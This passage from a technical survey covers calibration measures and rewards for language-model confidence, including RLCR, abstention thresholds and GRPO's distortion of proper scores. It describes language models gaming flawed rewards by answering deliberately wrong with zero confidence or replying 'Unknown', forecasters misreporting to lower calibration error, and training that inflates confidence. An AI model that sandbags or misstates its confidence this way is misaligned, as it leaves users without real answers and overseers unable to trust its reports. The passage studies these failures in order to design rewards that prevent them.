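A forecaster can even be calibrated without having credences. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. The adversary can defeat any fixed forecasting rule. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. But a forecaster that chooses its reports partly at random can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes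 are.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated without knowing how the weather is determined. In the proof, a "rainmaker" decides the weather each day by some strategy, possibly a random one. A forecaster who knew the strategy could announce each day's probability of rain and would be calibrated, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy. If the forecaster picks its reports from a finite list and the game lasts a fixed number of days, von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that one randomized strategy is good against all of the rainmaker's strategies. The forecaster can use it without knowing which strategy the rainmaker has chosen. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days suffice for an error of 0.1, and a million for 0.01.

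*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) draws the uncomfortable conclusion that a meteorologist with no information can imitate one who knows the true process that generates the weather. It also notes a more cheerful reading of the result, that long-run frequencies are always predictable.

The theorem limits what we can infer from a good calibration record, even if no language model actually runs such a procedure. A low Brier loss is harder to fake. If the events are independent fair coin flips, no strategy can keep the loss much below 0.25 in the long run. If the events have a pattern, only a forecaster that picks up some of it can get a lower loss. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is the better test of expertise.

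### Calibration measures that resist lying

Some researchers have tried to fix calibration error instead of abandoning it. They call a measure truthful if forecasters minimize their expected error under it by reporting their credences.

Haghtalab and colleagues compared existing measures by their "truthfulness gap", the difference between a truthful forecaster's error and the lowest error a forecaster could get by misreporting. For the summed version of ECE, there are cases where misreporting brings the error to zero while the truthful forecaster's error grows in proportion to the number of forecasts T. Several newer measures have smaller gaps, on the order of √T. One of them, smooth calibration error, replaces separate groups with weights that change gradually from one report to the next, so a tiny change in a report can't move it into a different group. Its gap appears for any series of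 independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, not only in odd examples like the blocks of three. In any such series, a truthful forecaster's smooth calibration error is on the order of √T, and misreporting can keep the error far below that.

Their repair is to compute smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts, where each forecast has an even chance of being included, and to average over all possible subsets. The liar in the blocks of three paired each coin flip with a false report so that the two errors would cancel. They no longer cancel reliably when the grader may count only one of the pair. Under the new measure, a truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. This limits the reward for lying, but it doesn't guarantee that the truth is the best report.

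The repaired measure also provides no guarantee for people who act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) looked for a measure that provides one. They started from U-calibration, which measures the worst regret of anyone who takes the reports at face value. Regret is how much worse that person did than if they had always acted on one fixed probability, chosen with hindsight.

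U-calibration rewards hedging. Suppose 100 bills each have a 20% chance of passing, another 100 each have an 80% chance, and a forecaster reports these probabilities. By luck, 23 of the first hundred pass. A company that prepares for a new law whenever its chance is above 21% didn't prepare for any of those bills. With hindsight, it would have done better to prepare for everything, so it has some regret. If the forecaster had said 40% and 60% instead, the company would have prepared for all 200 bills, as under the best fixed policy, and would have no regret. A company with a threshold of 30% would have no regret either, even though the exaggerated 40% led it to prepare for 100 bills that it should have ignored, because the best fixed policy makes the same mistake. In Qiao and Zhao's analysis of this case, the truthful forecaster's expected error is on the order of √T, while the hedger's is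 practically zero, and counting only a random half of the forecasts doesn't help.

They also prove that no measure can have all the properties they wanted. If a measure gives a low error to a forecaster who says 50% about fair coins, and always limits the regret of people who rely on the reports, then in some cases it heavily penalizes truthful reports. The proof uses events with probabilities extremely close to 50%. The next probability is slightly higher after an event happens and slightly lower after one doesn't, and the steps keep shrinking. Afterwards, there is some threshold where every event with a probability below it happened and every event above it didn't. Someone who acted only when the reported probability was above that threshold was wrong nearly every time, and would have done better with a forecaster who rounded every report to 50%.

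The construction depends on unlimited precision, so it fails if the probabilities contain a little random noise. With such noise, Qiao and Zhao's measure limits regret and is approximately truthful. It again counts only a random half of the forecasts, adds up the errors of those below a cut-off, and uses the cut-off where the total error is largest.

### An exactly truthful calibration error

Hartline and colleagues found a measure under which no lie does better than the truth. It applies to a simpler situation, where the forecaster makes all its reports before seeing any outcome and the events are independent. They call it averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. The grader picks a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, puts reports below q in one group and the rest in the other, squares each group's total error, and averages over all possible boundaries:

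ATB = E_q [ (Σ_{r_i < q} (r_i − x_i))² + (Σ_{r_i ≥ q} (r_i − x_i))² ] / T².

It is truthful because the variances of independent events add up. Take any group of forecasts. The expected square of its total error is

(Σ (r_i − p_i))² + Σ p_i(1 − p_i),

where the first term comes from misreporting and the second from chance. Adding up the groups, the chance terms come to Σ p_i(1 − p_i) over all the forecasts, no matter how the reports divide them. The forecaster can't reduce this amount by moving forecasts from one group to another. It can only affect the misreporting terms, and these are zero if it tells the truth.

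The ordinary squared version of ECE lacks this property because it divides each group's squared total by the size of the group. Each group then contributes about the same amount of chance error, so a forecaster can remove most of it by merging ten groups into one. Leaving out that division is enough to make the measure truthful. The random boundary serves a different purpose, which is to eventually expose errors in any part of the scale. With a single fixed group, a forecaster would only have to get its average right.

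### What a truthful calibration measure still does not reward

ATB removes the reward for lying but leaves very little reward for knowledge. By the formula above, a forecaster who has seen the whole batch of questions can report the average of its credences every time and expect the same error as if it had reported each credence truthfully. This is because all its reports fall on the same side of every boundary, and the differences between its reports and its credences add up to zero.

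A forecaster that knows only the long-run base rate does slightly worse on ATB than a truthful one, but the difference shrinks as the record grows. Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is its Brier loss divided by T, the number of forecasts. In the earlier example of probabilities spread between 1/3 and 2/3, with 1,000 forecasts, always saying 50% raises the expected ATB by about 0.000009 over truthful reporting. Adding one percentage point to each true probability raises it by about 0.000089, almost ten times as much. The order reverses under the Brier score, where always saying 50% raises the expected loss by 0.0093 and the one-point bias raises it by 0.0001. An engineer who trained a model on ATB would therefore mostly be rewarding it for removing small biases.

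The guarantee also fails if the events depend on each other. Exactly one cardinal becomes pope, so the forecaster that gives each cardinal a 1% chance has an ATB of zero whoever is elected. It still beats the informed forecaster.

Language models choose the answer that they then give a confidence for, and Lu and colleagues show that a truthful measure doesn't stay truthful when applied to these confidences. If the chosen answer has a probability q of being right, even an honest confidence adds a chance error proportional to q(1 − q). This error is largest at 50%, so a model may be able to lower it by choosing an answer that it considers less likely. Their correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers, which changes q(1 − q) into 1 − q². This falls as q rises, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating that answer's probability.

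Lu and colleagues also compared the usual and truthful measures on nine image classifiers, each saved at many points during training. Under the usual measures, changing the number of groups could reverse the relation between calibration and accuracy, so that with some groupings the better classifiers looked less calibrated. Someone choosing a version by its calibration error could have picked a worse one. The truthful measures ranked the versions in nearly the same order whatever the number of groups. However, the classifiers were already close to calibrated because the researchers had adjusted their probabilities after training. They warn that their guarantee about rankings may not carry over to language models that have been through further training, which are often badly calibrated.

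### What calibration error is good for

A Brier loss of 0.21 might come from an honest forecaster facing questions that nobody could call with more than 70% confidence, or from an overconfident one facing easy questions. The total doesn't tell these apart, but the calibration term helps to, which is why Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration together with the Brier and log scores. (How many forecasts that takes is a question for the discussion of judging a record.)

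Calibration also matters to people who use the forecasts, and Foster and Hart show that it has the same meaning for every decision. Each decision problem generates its own proper score. The calibration term of that score is exactly the regret of someone who takes the reports at face value, compared with someone who has learned how often the event happens when each number is reported. If the ordinary squared calibration term goes to zero, so does this regret, for every decision with bounded stakes. For example, a company that relies on calibrated reports will not later find that it should have treated every "70%" as 50%.

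Miscalibration is also easier to fix than a lack of information. Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one. Its ECE is 0.25, while a forecaster that always says 50% has an ECE of about zero. But anyone with the record of forecasts and outcomes can correct the first forecaster by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, and so predict the weather perfectly. The second forecaster can't be corrected this way because it gives the same report before rainy and dry days.

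An engineer can make the correction before the record is complete. In their earlier paper, Foster and Hart replace each new report with the frequency so far among events that received the same report. In the long run, this lowers the Brier loss by at least the full calibration term, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. So the engineer can train a model on a proper score, which rewards discrimination, and correct any remaining miscalibration outside the model, so the model gains nothing by lying to reduce it. There may be little left to correct, since training on the log score alone removed more than half of the calibration error in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues.

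## Writing a reward for both the answer and the stated confidence

When someone asks a system whether a bill will pass, the asker chooses the event and the system controls only its reported probability. When a language model answers an open question, it writes an answer and states a confidence, which the grader scores against whether the answer was right. The event being scored is that the answer is right, so the model chooses the event when it chooses the answer. A proper score gives it an incentive to state its confidence truthfully, but not to choose an answer that is likely to be right.

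### Two rewards that fail

Suppose a user asks where a little-known poet was born, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If the reward is the negative of the Brier loss, giving that guess with an honest confidence of 30% earns −0.21 on average. Answering "the Moon" with a confidence of 0% earns 0, the highest possible reward. Under the log score, the honest attempt earns −0.611 on average and "the Moon" again earns 0. Because a model can almost always find an answer that is certain to be wrong but can rarely be certain of being right, both scores reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt, even on questions the model would get right 99% of the time.

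Engineers who train models to reason usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, the guess about the poet earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. The reward is also the same whatever confidence the model states.

Most public tests of language models give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time, but it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

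### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two rewards in a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Write x = 1 if the grader marks the answer right and x = 0 if not, and r for the stated confidence. The reward is

x − (r − x)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − r)², and a wrong one earns −r².

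Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The bonus for correctness doesn't depend on r, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating r = p, as under the Brier score alone. It then expects p from the bonus and loses p(1 − p) to the squared error, which leaves

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual chance that it is right. The honest guess about the poet now earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0 for "the Moon".

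### How much weight the score can have

An engineer who cares about calibration might want to give the squared error more weight. If it counts double, the best expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the model's best answer is more likely wrong than right (p < 1/2). On those questions, the model gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose than by trying. The log score with a weight of 1 is worse still, because trying gives the higher expected reward only when p is above about 0.648.

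The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt. Deliberate failure with a confidence of 0% earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | RLCR | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
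| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

When a model states low confidence, a right answer has a larger loss than a wrong one, because the model has underrated it. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as this difference at every stated confidence r. Under the Brier score, the difference is (1 − r)² − r² = 1 − 2r, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. Under the log score, it is ln((1 − r)/r), which grows without limit as r approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

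The log score becomes safe if the model can't state extreme confidences. If the lowest allowed confidence is 1/203, the difference is at most ln 202, or about 5.3, so a log score with a weight of 1/5.3 satisfies the condition. Tan and colleagues tested this weight and found no sign of deliberate failure. They trace this kind of truncated log score to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

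### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

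| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and removed nearly all of the calibration error. Its Brier loss was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness only. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% every time would have had a loss of about 0.24. Most of the gain therefore came from reducing overconfidence, and a smaller part came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one rose to 69% from 50%, which is what random confidences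 would give.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR again matched the accuracy of ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate model trained only to judge the answers had the same calibration error as RLCR and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, so the results there are less impressive than the comparison suggests. Averages over datasets can also mislead. The model trained only on correctness stated confidences between 85% and 100% on almost every question. This made it look well calibrated on one common-sense dataset, where every method got about 90% right.

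In RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of the reward, Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained only on correctness. That model's calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to just 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

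### Which rewards make trying worthwhile

Tan and colleagues worked out every smooth reward of this type that resists deliberate failure. They let the reward be any pair of functions, f(r) for a right answer and g(r) for a wrong one. Honesty and full effort are always among the best strategies exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The slopes of the functions satisfy f′(r) = (1 − r)w(r) and g′(r) = −r·w(r), for some function w that is never negative.
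2. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: f(0) ≥ g(0).

The first condition makes the reward proper. The expected reward is p·f(r) + (1 − p)·g(r), and its slope in r is (p − r)w(r). The expected reward therefore rises until r reaches p and falls afterwards, so stating p maximizes it. The function w is the weight on each decision threshold from the comparison of the log and Brier scores.

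The second condition ensures that an honest model never lowers its expected reward by becoming more likely to answer correctly. That expected reward is V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), and its slope is f(p) − g(p) because the other terms cancel. Since f never falls and g never rises, f(0) ≥ g(0) implies f(p) ≥ g(p) at every confidence p, so V never falls. If g(0) is larger than f(0), V slopes downward near zero, and a model with a small chance of success could raise its expected reward by making that chance smaller.

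If w is positive everywhere, only an honest report maximizes the expected reward, and a better chance of success always raises that reward. RLCR meets this stronger condition, with w equal to 2 at every confidence and both functions starting at 0. A reward for correctness alone meets only the weaker condition. A better chance of success never lowers the expected reward, but w is zero, so the stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

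V is also convex, so partial effort is never better than both full effort and complete failure. Under a flawed reward, full effort does better than complete failure only above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.648.

### Deliberate failure in training

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit flawed rewards by training three small open models: Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, along with HotpotQA and a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random, which makes a question harder if its answer depended on a missing text. Like Damani and colleagues, they left out a common step that rescales rewards during training. The next section discusses that step.

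The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 after training with each reward.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| RLCR | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.312 | 0.398 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.319 | 0.000 |
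| Correctness and log | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
| Brier only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term had the effect the algebra predicts. It cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, compared with training on correctness only. By the end of training, a model might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that this failure is easy to miss, since overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model stops attempting the hardest questions.

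The effect varied unpredictably across the other datasets. On DeepMath, both flawed combinations brought accuracy to nearly zero, even on the easy questions. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term did almost no harm, although the model got only a third of the hard questions right and so had an incentive to fail many of them. On ordinary HotpotQA, every reward that included correctness gave an accuracy of about 65%. The incentive alone doesn't make accuracy collapse, since the model also has to happen to find the strategy during training. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when this happens to future work.

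Damani and colleagues had a similar experience with the log score. On HotpotQA, replacing the Brier term with a log term lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%, with no collapse. They then built a small game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the log term answered −1, which was not one of the options, with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. The RLCR model kept guessing, with 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. The game's instructions mentioned that the model could answer −1 if it was unsure, so it didn't have to discover that answer by itself.

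### Scoring the confidence without touching the answer

Engineers can also use a pure score safely if it doesn't influence the answer. Two earlier methods reward only the quality of the stated confidence. Rewarding Doubt uses a clipped log score, and SaySelf uses a Brier score. Damani and colleagues adapted this approach to a model they had already trained for accuracy. When they used a pure Brier reward to reinforce the whole response, including the reasoning and the answer, accuracy fell to zero, while the Brier loss was also zero, the best possible score. When they reinforced only the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, well down from 0.37 but still above RLCR's 0.03.

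ConfTuner fine-tunes a model on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues describe its loss as a version of the Brier loss adapted to a fixed list of possible confidences. LoVeC, another recent method, extends the log reward to long texts by having the model state a confidence after each sentence and checking each sentence separately.

### Making "I don't know" a reasonable answer

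Many exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed doing this openly with language models. The question comes with a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

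from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

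The team also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and says nothing if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer trying to rank higher on a leaderboard would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the remedy raised every model's score.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of half a point for abstaining, it reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, but its stated confidences had a calibration error of 0.31.

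### Averaging over thresholds

Using every threshold at once solves this problem and gives a proper score again. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence r, and the grader then picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If r is below t, the grader treats the response as "I don't know" and gives t points. Otherwise, the answer earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A right answer earns an average of r points from the fraction r of thresholds where it counts, plus (1 − r²)/2 from the remaining thresholds. A wrong answer earns only the (1 − r²)/2. Doubling these totals and subtracting 1 gives 2r − r² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is the RLCR reward.

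They also compared the two approaches by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Putting a random threshold in each question had little effect on the model's behavior, and it declined to answer too often even at a threshold of zero. Asking for a confidence and using the averaged reward worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, this method gave a Brier loss of 0.161 and an accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 0.518 and 36.1% after training on correctness only.

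On SimpleQA, the model's Brier loss fell from 0.762 to 0.341, but it was still far too confident about facts it didn't know. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and stating 6% confidence every time would have given a loss of about 0.055. Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the model had learned a skill that transfers to other subjects, because its calibration on SimpleQA was similar to that of some much larger models.

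The training algorithm also produced another source of confidence, the critic, which is a second network that learns to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. The critic doesn't write the answers, so it can't improve its predictions by producing answers that are sure to be wrong. Its Brier loss was lower than that of the stated confidences on BeyondAIME (0.141) but higher on SimpleQA (0.525).

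### Rewards that lean toward caution

Averaging the original point scheme, with its penalty of t/(1 − t), over the thresholds t gives a different reward, which is r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid, and it satisfies their stronger condition. It puts more weight on high thresholds because the penalty grows quickly as t approaches 1.

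Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, as under the Brier score, stating 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by about 0.130 and stating 50% by 0.047. The best report is still 70%, but training is imperfect, and a model's remaining errors are likely to understate its confidence, since that loses less reward.

Tan and colleagues built a series of sound rewards, ranging from those that punish underconfidence more to those that punish overconfidence more. The confidence of models trained with them mostly shifted in the expected direction. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. Training only on correctness produced the most overconfidence. On BigMath, RLCR and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models.

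A sound reward can still train a model poorly. On DeepMath, the hybrid reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy on easy questions to 0.331, compared with 0.511 for RLCR and 0.531 for the correctness-only reward. This may be because the hybrid gives little reward for progress on hard questions. A model that has a 30% chance of success and reports it honestly has an expected reward of 0.30 under correctness only, 0.09 under RLCR and 0.05 under the hybrid. Even under RLCR, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

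### More than one answer or claim

A single answer with one confidence doesn't show how much probability the model gives to other answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer could be right, so the total should be at most 100%. RLCR's total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

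*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If only one answer can be right, a formatting rule also keeps the total confidence at or below 100%. With one answer, this is the same as RLCR. With three, each right answer still adds a full point, but only a third of each answer's squared error is subtracted, so the reward encourages unlikely guesses more. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under RLCR. The smaller penalty also weakens the incentive to state each confidence accurately.

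The method was tested on medical cases where several diagnoses could be right. A model that listed three diagnoses got an average of 0.77 right per case, compared with 0.65 for an RLCR model that answered three separate times, and used less than half as much text. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, versus 55% for the RLCR model.

Wu and colleagues instead ask the model for its confidence in each step of a solution, although the grader checks only the final answer. They combine these confidences into one number and score that. If they multiply them, ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which may be a fair estimate for a wrong solution even though 80% is too high for many of its steps. Using the lowest confidence encourages the model to identify the weakest step, and in their tests it gave better-calibrated confidences for individual steps. With either method, the score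 is proper only for the combined number, so it rewards an honest probability that the final answer is right but doesn't guarantee an honest probability for any single step.

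## Keeping the training algorithm from distorting the score

A strictly proper reward can still train a model to exaggerate. Under such a reward, the honest report has the best expected score, but the training algorithm never calculates that expectation. It repeatedly samples a few responses, scores them and adjusts the model slightly. The model moves toward the honest report only if these adjustments follow the expected score on average. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm, they don't, because of the rescaling step that Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left out.

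### Learning from sampled reports

A language model that answers the same question twice may write 70% the first time and 80% the second, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Policy-gradient training uses this variation. The engineer scores each response and changes the model's parameters so that responses with high scores become more likely. If ρ(r) is the probability that the model writes the report r, the basic update is

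S(r, x) · ∇ ln ρ(r),

where ∇ ln ρ(r) is the direction of parameter change that makes r more likely fastest. On average, over many reports and outcomes, these updates raise the expected score. The outcomes are real ones, so if events that look alike to the model happen 70% of the time, a strictly proper score pushes its reports on them toward 70%. That frequency is p in what follows.

Single scores are noisy, so algorithms usually compare each one with a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a critic's prediction of the reward as the baseline. GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of G reports on the same question, scores them all against the same outcome, and replaces each score S_i in the update with an "advantage":

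A_i = (S_i − S̄) / (σ + ε).

Here S̄ is the group's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Subtracting the mean is harmless because it only shrinks the average update by the factor 1 − 1/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. The factor appears because S_i − S̄ equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between S_i and the average score of the other reports. The model draws those reports independently of report i, so their average score does not depend on the value of report i. Subtracting such a constant does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible reports must still add up to one after the update.

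### What the division does to two reports

Suppose p is 0.7 and the model samples two reports, 70% and 80%, under the Brier score.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 80%, mean subtracted | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 80%, also divided by σ | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

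After the subtraction, the exaggerated report of 80% still has a negative expected advantage, as it should, because its Brier penalty if the event doesn't happen is three times its reward if the event does. Division makes the penalty and the reward the same size. Since the event happens more often than not, training then favors the exaggerated report.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between them. The update therefore depends on which report did better, but not on how much better it did.

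### The distorted target

For larger groups, let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports get if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it does not. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the expected advantage of a report r is then approximately

p · (S(r, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (S(r, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

leaving out ε. The means don't depend on r, so what matters is that S(r, 1) has the weight p/σ₁ and S(r, 0) has the weight (1 − p)/σ₀. Rescaling these weights to add up to one gives the expected score of a forecaster with a different credence:

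p* = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

A strictly proper score therefore pushes the reports toward p*. The two targets agree only if the scores have the same spread under both outcomes.

Take p = 0.7 again, with the reports clustered near 0.7. Under the Brier score, raising a report by a small amount d adds 0.6d to its reward if the event happens and subtracts 1.4d if it doesn't. The spreads σ₁ and σ₀ are therefore in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, and

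p* = (0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.845.

Choosing a different proper score doesn't help. The log score gives the same target, because its slopes at 0.7 have sizes 1/0.7 and 1/0.3, which are in the same ratio of 3 to 7. Every smooth, strictly proper score gives this target, because its slopes at r are (1 − r)w(r) and −r·w(r), and the weight w(r) cancels in their ratio.

Once the reports move to 0.845, the spreads change and so does the target. When reports cluster near any r, the odds of the target are the odds of p (p/(1 − p)) multiplied by the odds of r. The target is 0.927 when the reports are at 0.845, and 0.967 when they reach 0.927. Real training takes smaller steps, but whenever p is above 50% the target is higher than the reports, so they keep climbing toward 100%. When p is below 50%, they fall toward 0%. Within a tight cluster, the division has in effect turned a proper score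 into absolute error, which rewards the same kind of exaggeration.

The distortion may not appear early in training. If the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the target is correct. The distortion appears as the reports become more similar.

Ye and colleagues show in another way that the division loses essential information. Suppose an engineer doubles every reward that the model gets when the event happens. The score is no longer proper, since a forecaster with a credence of 70% would do best by reporting 82%. But the standard deviation in those groups also doubles, so the advantages stay the same apart from the effect of the tiny ε. The algorithm therefore makes essentially the same updates for two rewards with different best reports, so it can't be optimizing both.

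### Two tests of the prediction

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a minimal model instead of a real language model. The model could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%, and its reward was the log score. They trained it on 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true probability. With the division, the trained model reported 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Without the division, its reports matched the true probabilities.

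They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on results from a biology experiment. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes for which it had seen no such results in training.

| Training | Synthetic calibration error | Synthetic accuracy | Gene calibration error | Gene accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
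| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

The synthetic figure matches the theory, because a model that always claims 99% confidence and is right 75% of the time has a calibration error of 0.24. Accuracy hardly changes in either test, since the reports stay on the same side of 50%.

The gene experiment evaluated all the models at the same training step to see where training led, even though the GRPO model's score on validation questions had started to fall early on. Stopping at the best validation score would probably have produced a less overconfident model. PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model. Even severe clipping left the synthetic results almost unchanged.

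### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the formula to questions with several possible outcomes. The target for each outcome is its probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the targets add up to one. This sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise, it can flatten the forecast or shift probability to unexpected outcomes.

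Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The model's sampled reports give the third candidate either 19% or 21%, the second either 24% or 36%, and the first the rest. If the four combinations are equally common, the spreads of the log score are about 0.12, 0.20 and 0.05. The distorted targets are then 43%, 15% and 42%, so the third candidate's target is about twice its actual chance, only because the reports nearly agreed on it.

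Their test used GLM-4.5-Air, the model they trained to search news archives. They trained it with and without the division under each of two rewards, keeping everything else the same. The table gives results on 3,188 forecasts at training step 39. Invalid answers received the worst possible score.

| Reward | Division | Brier loss | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
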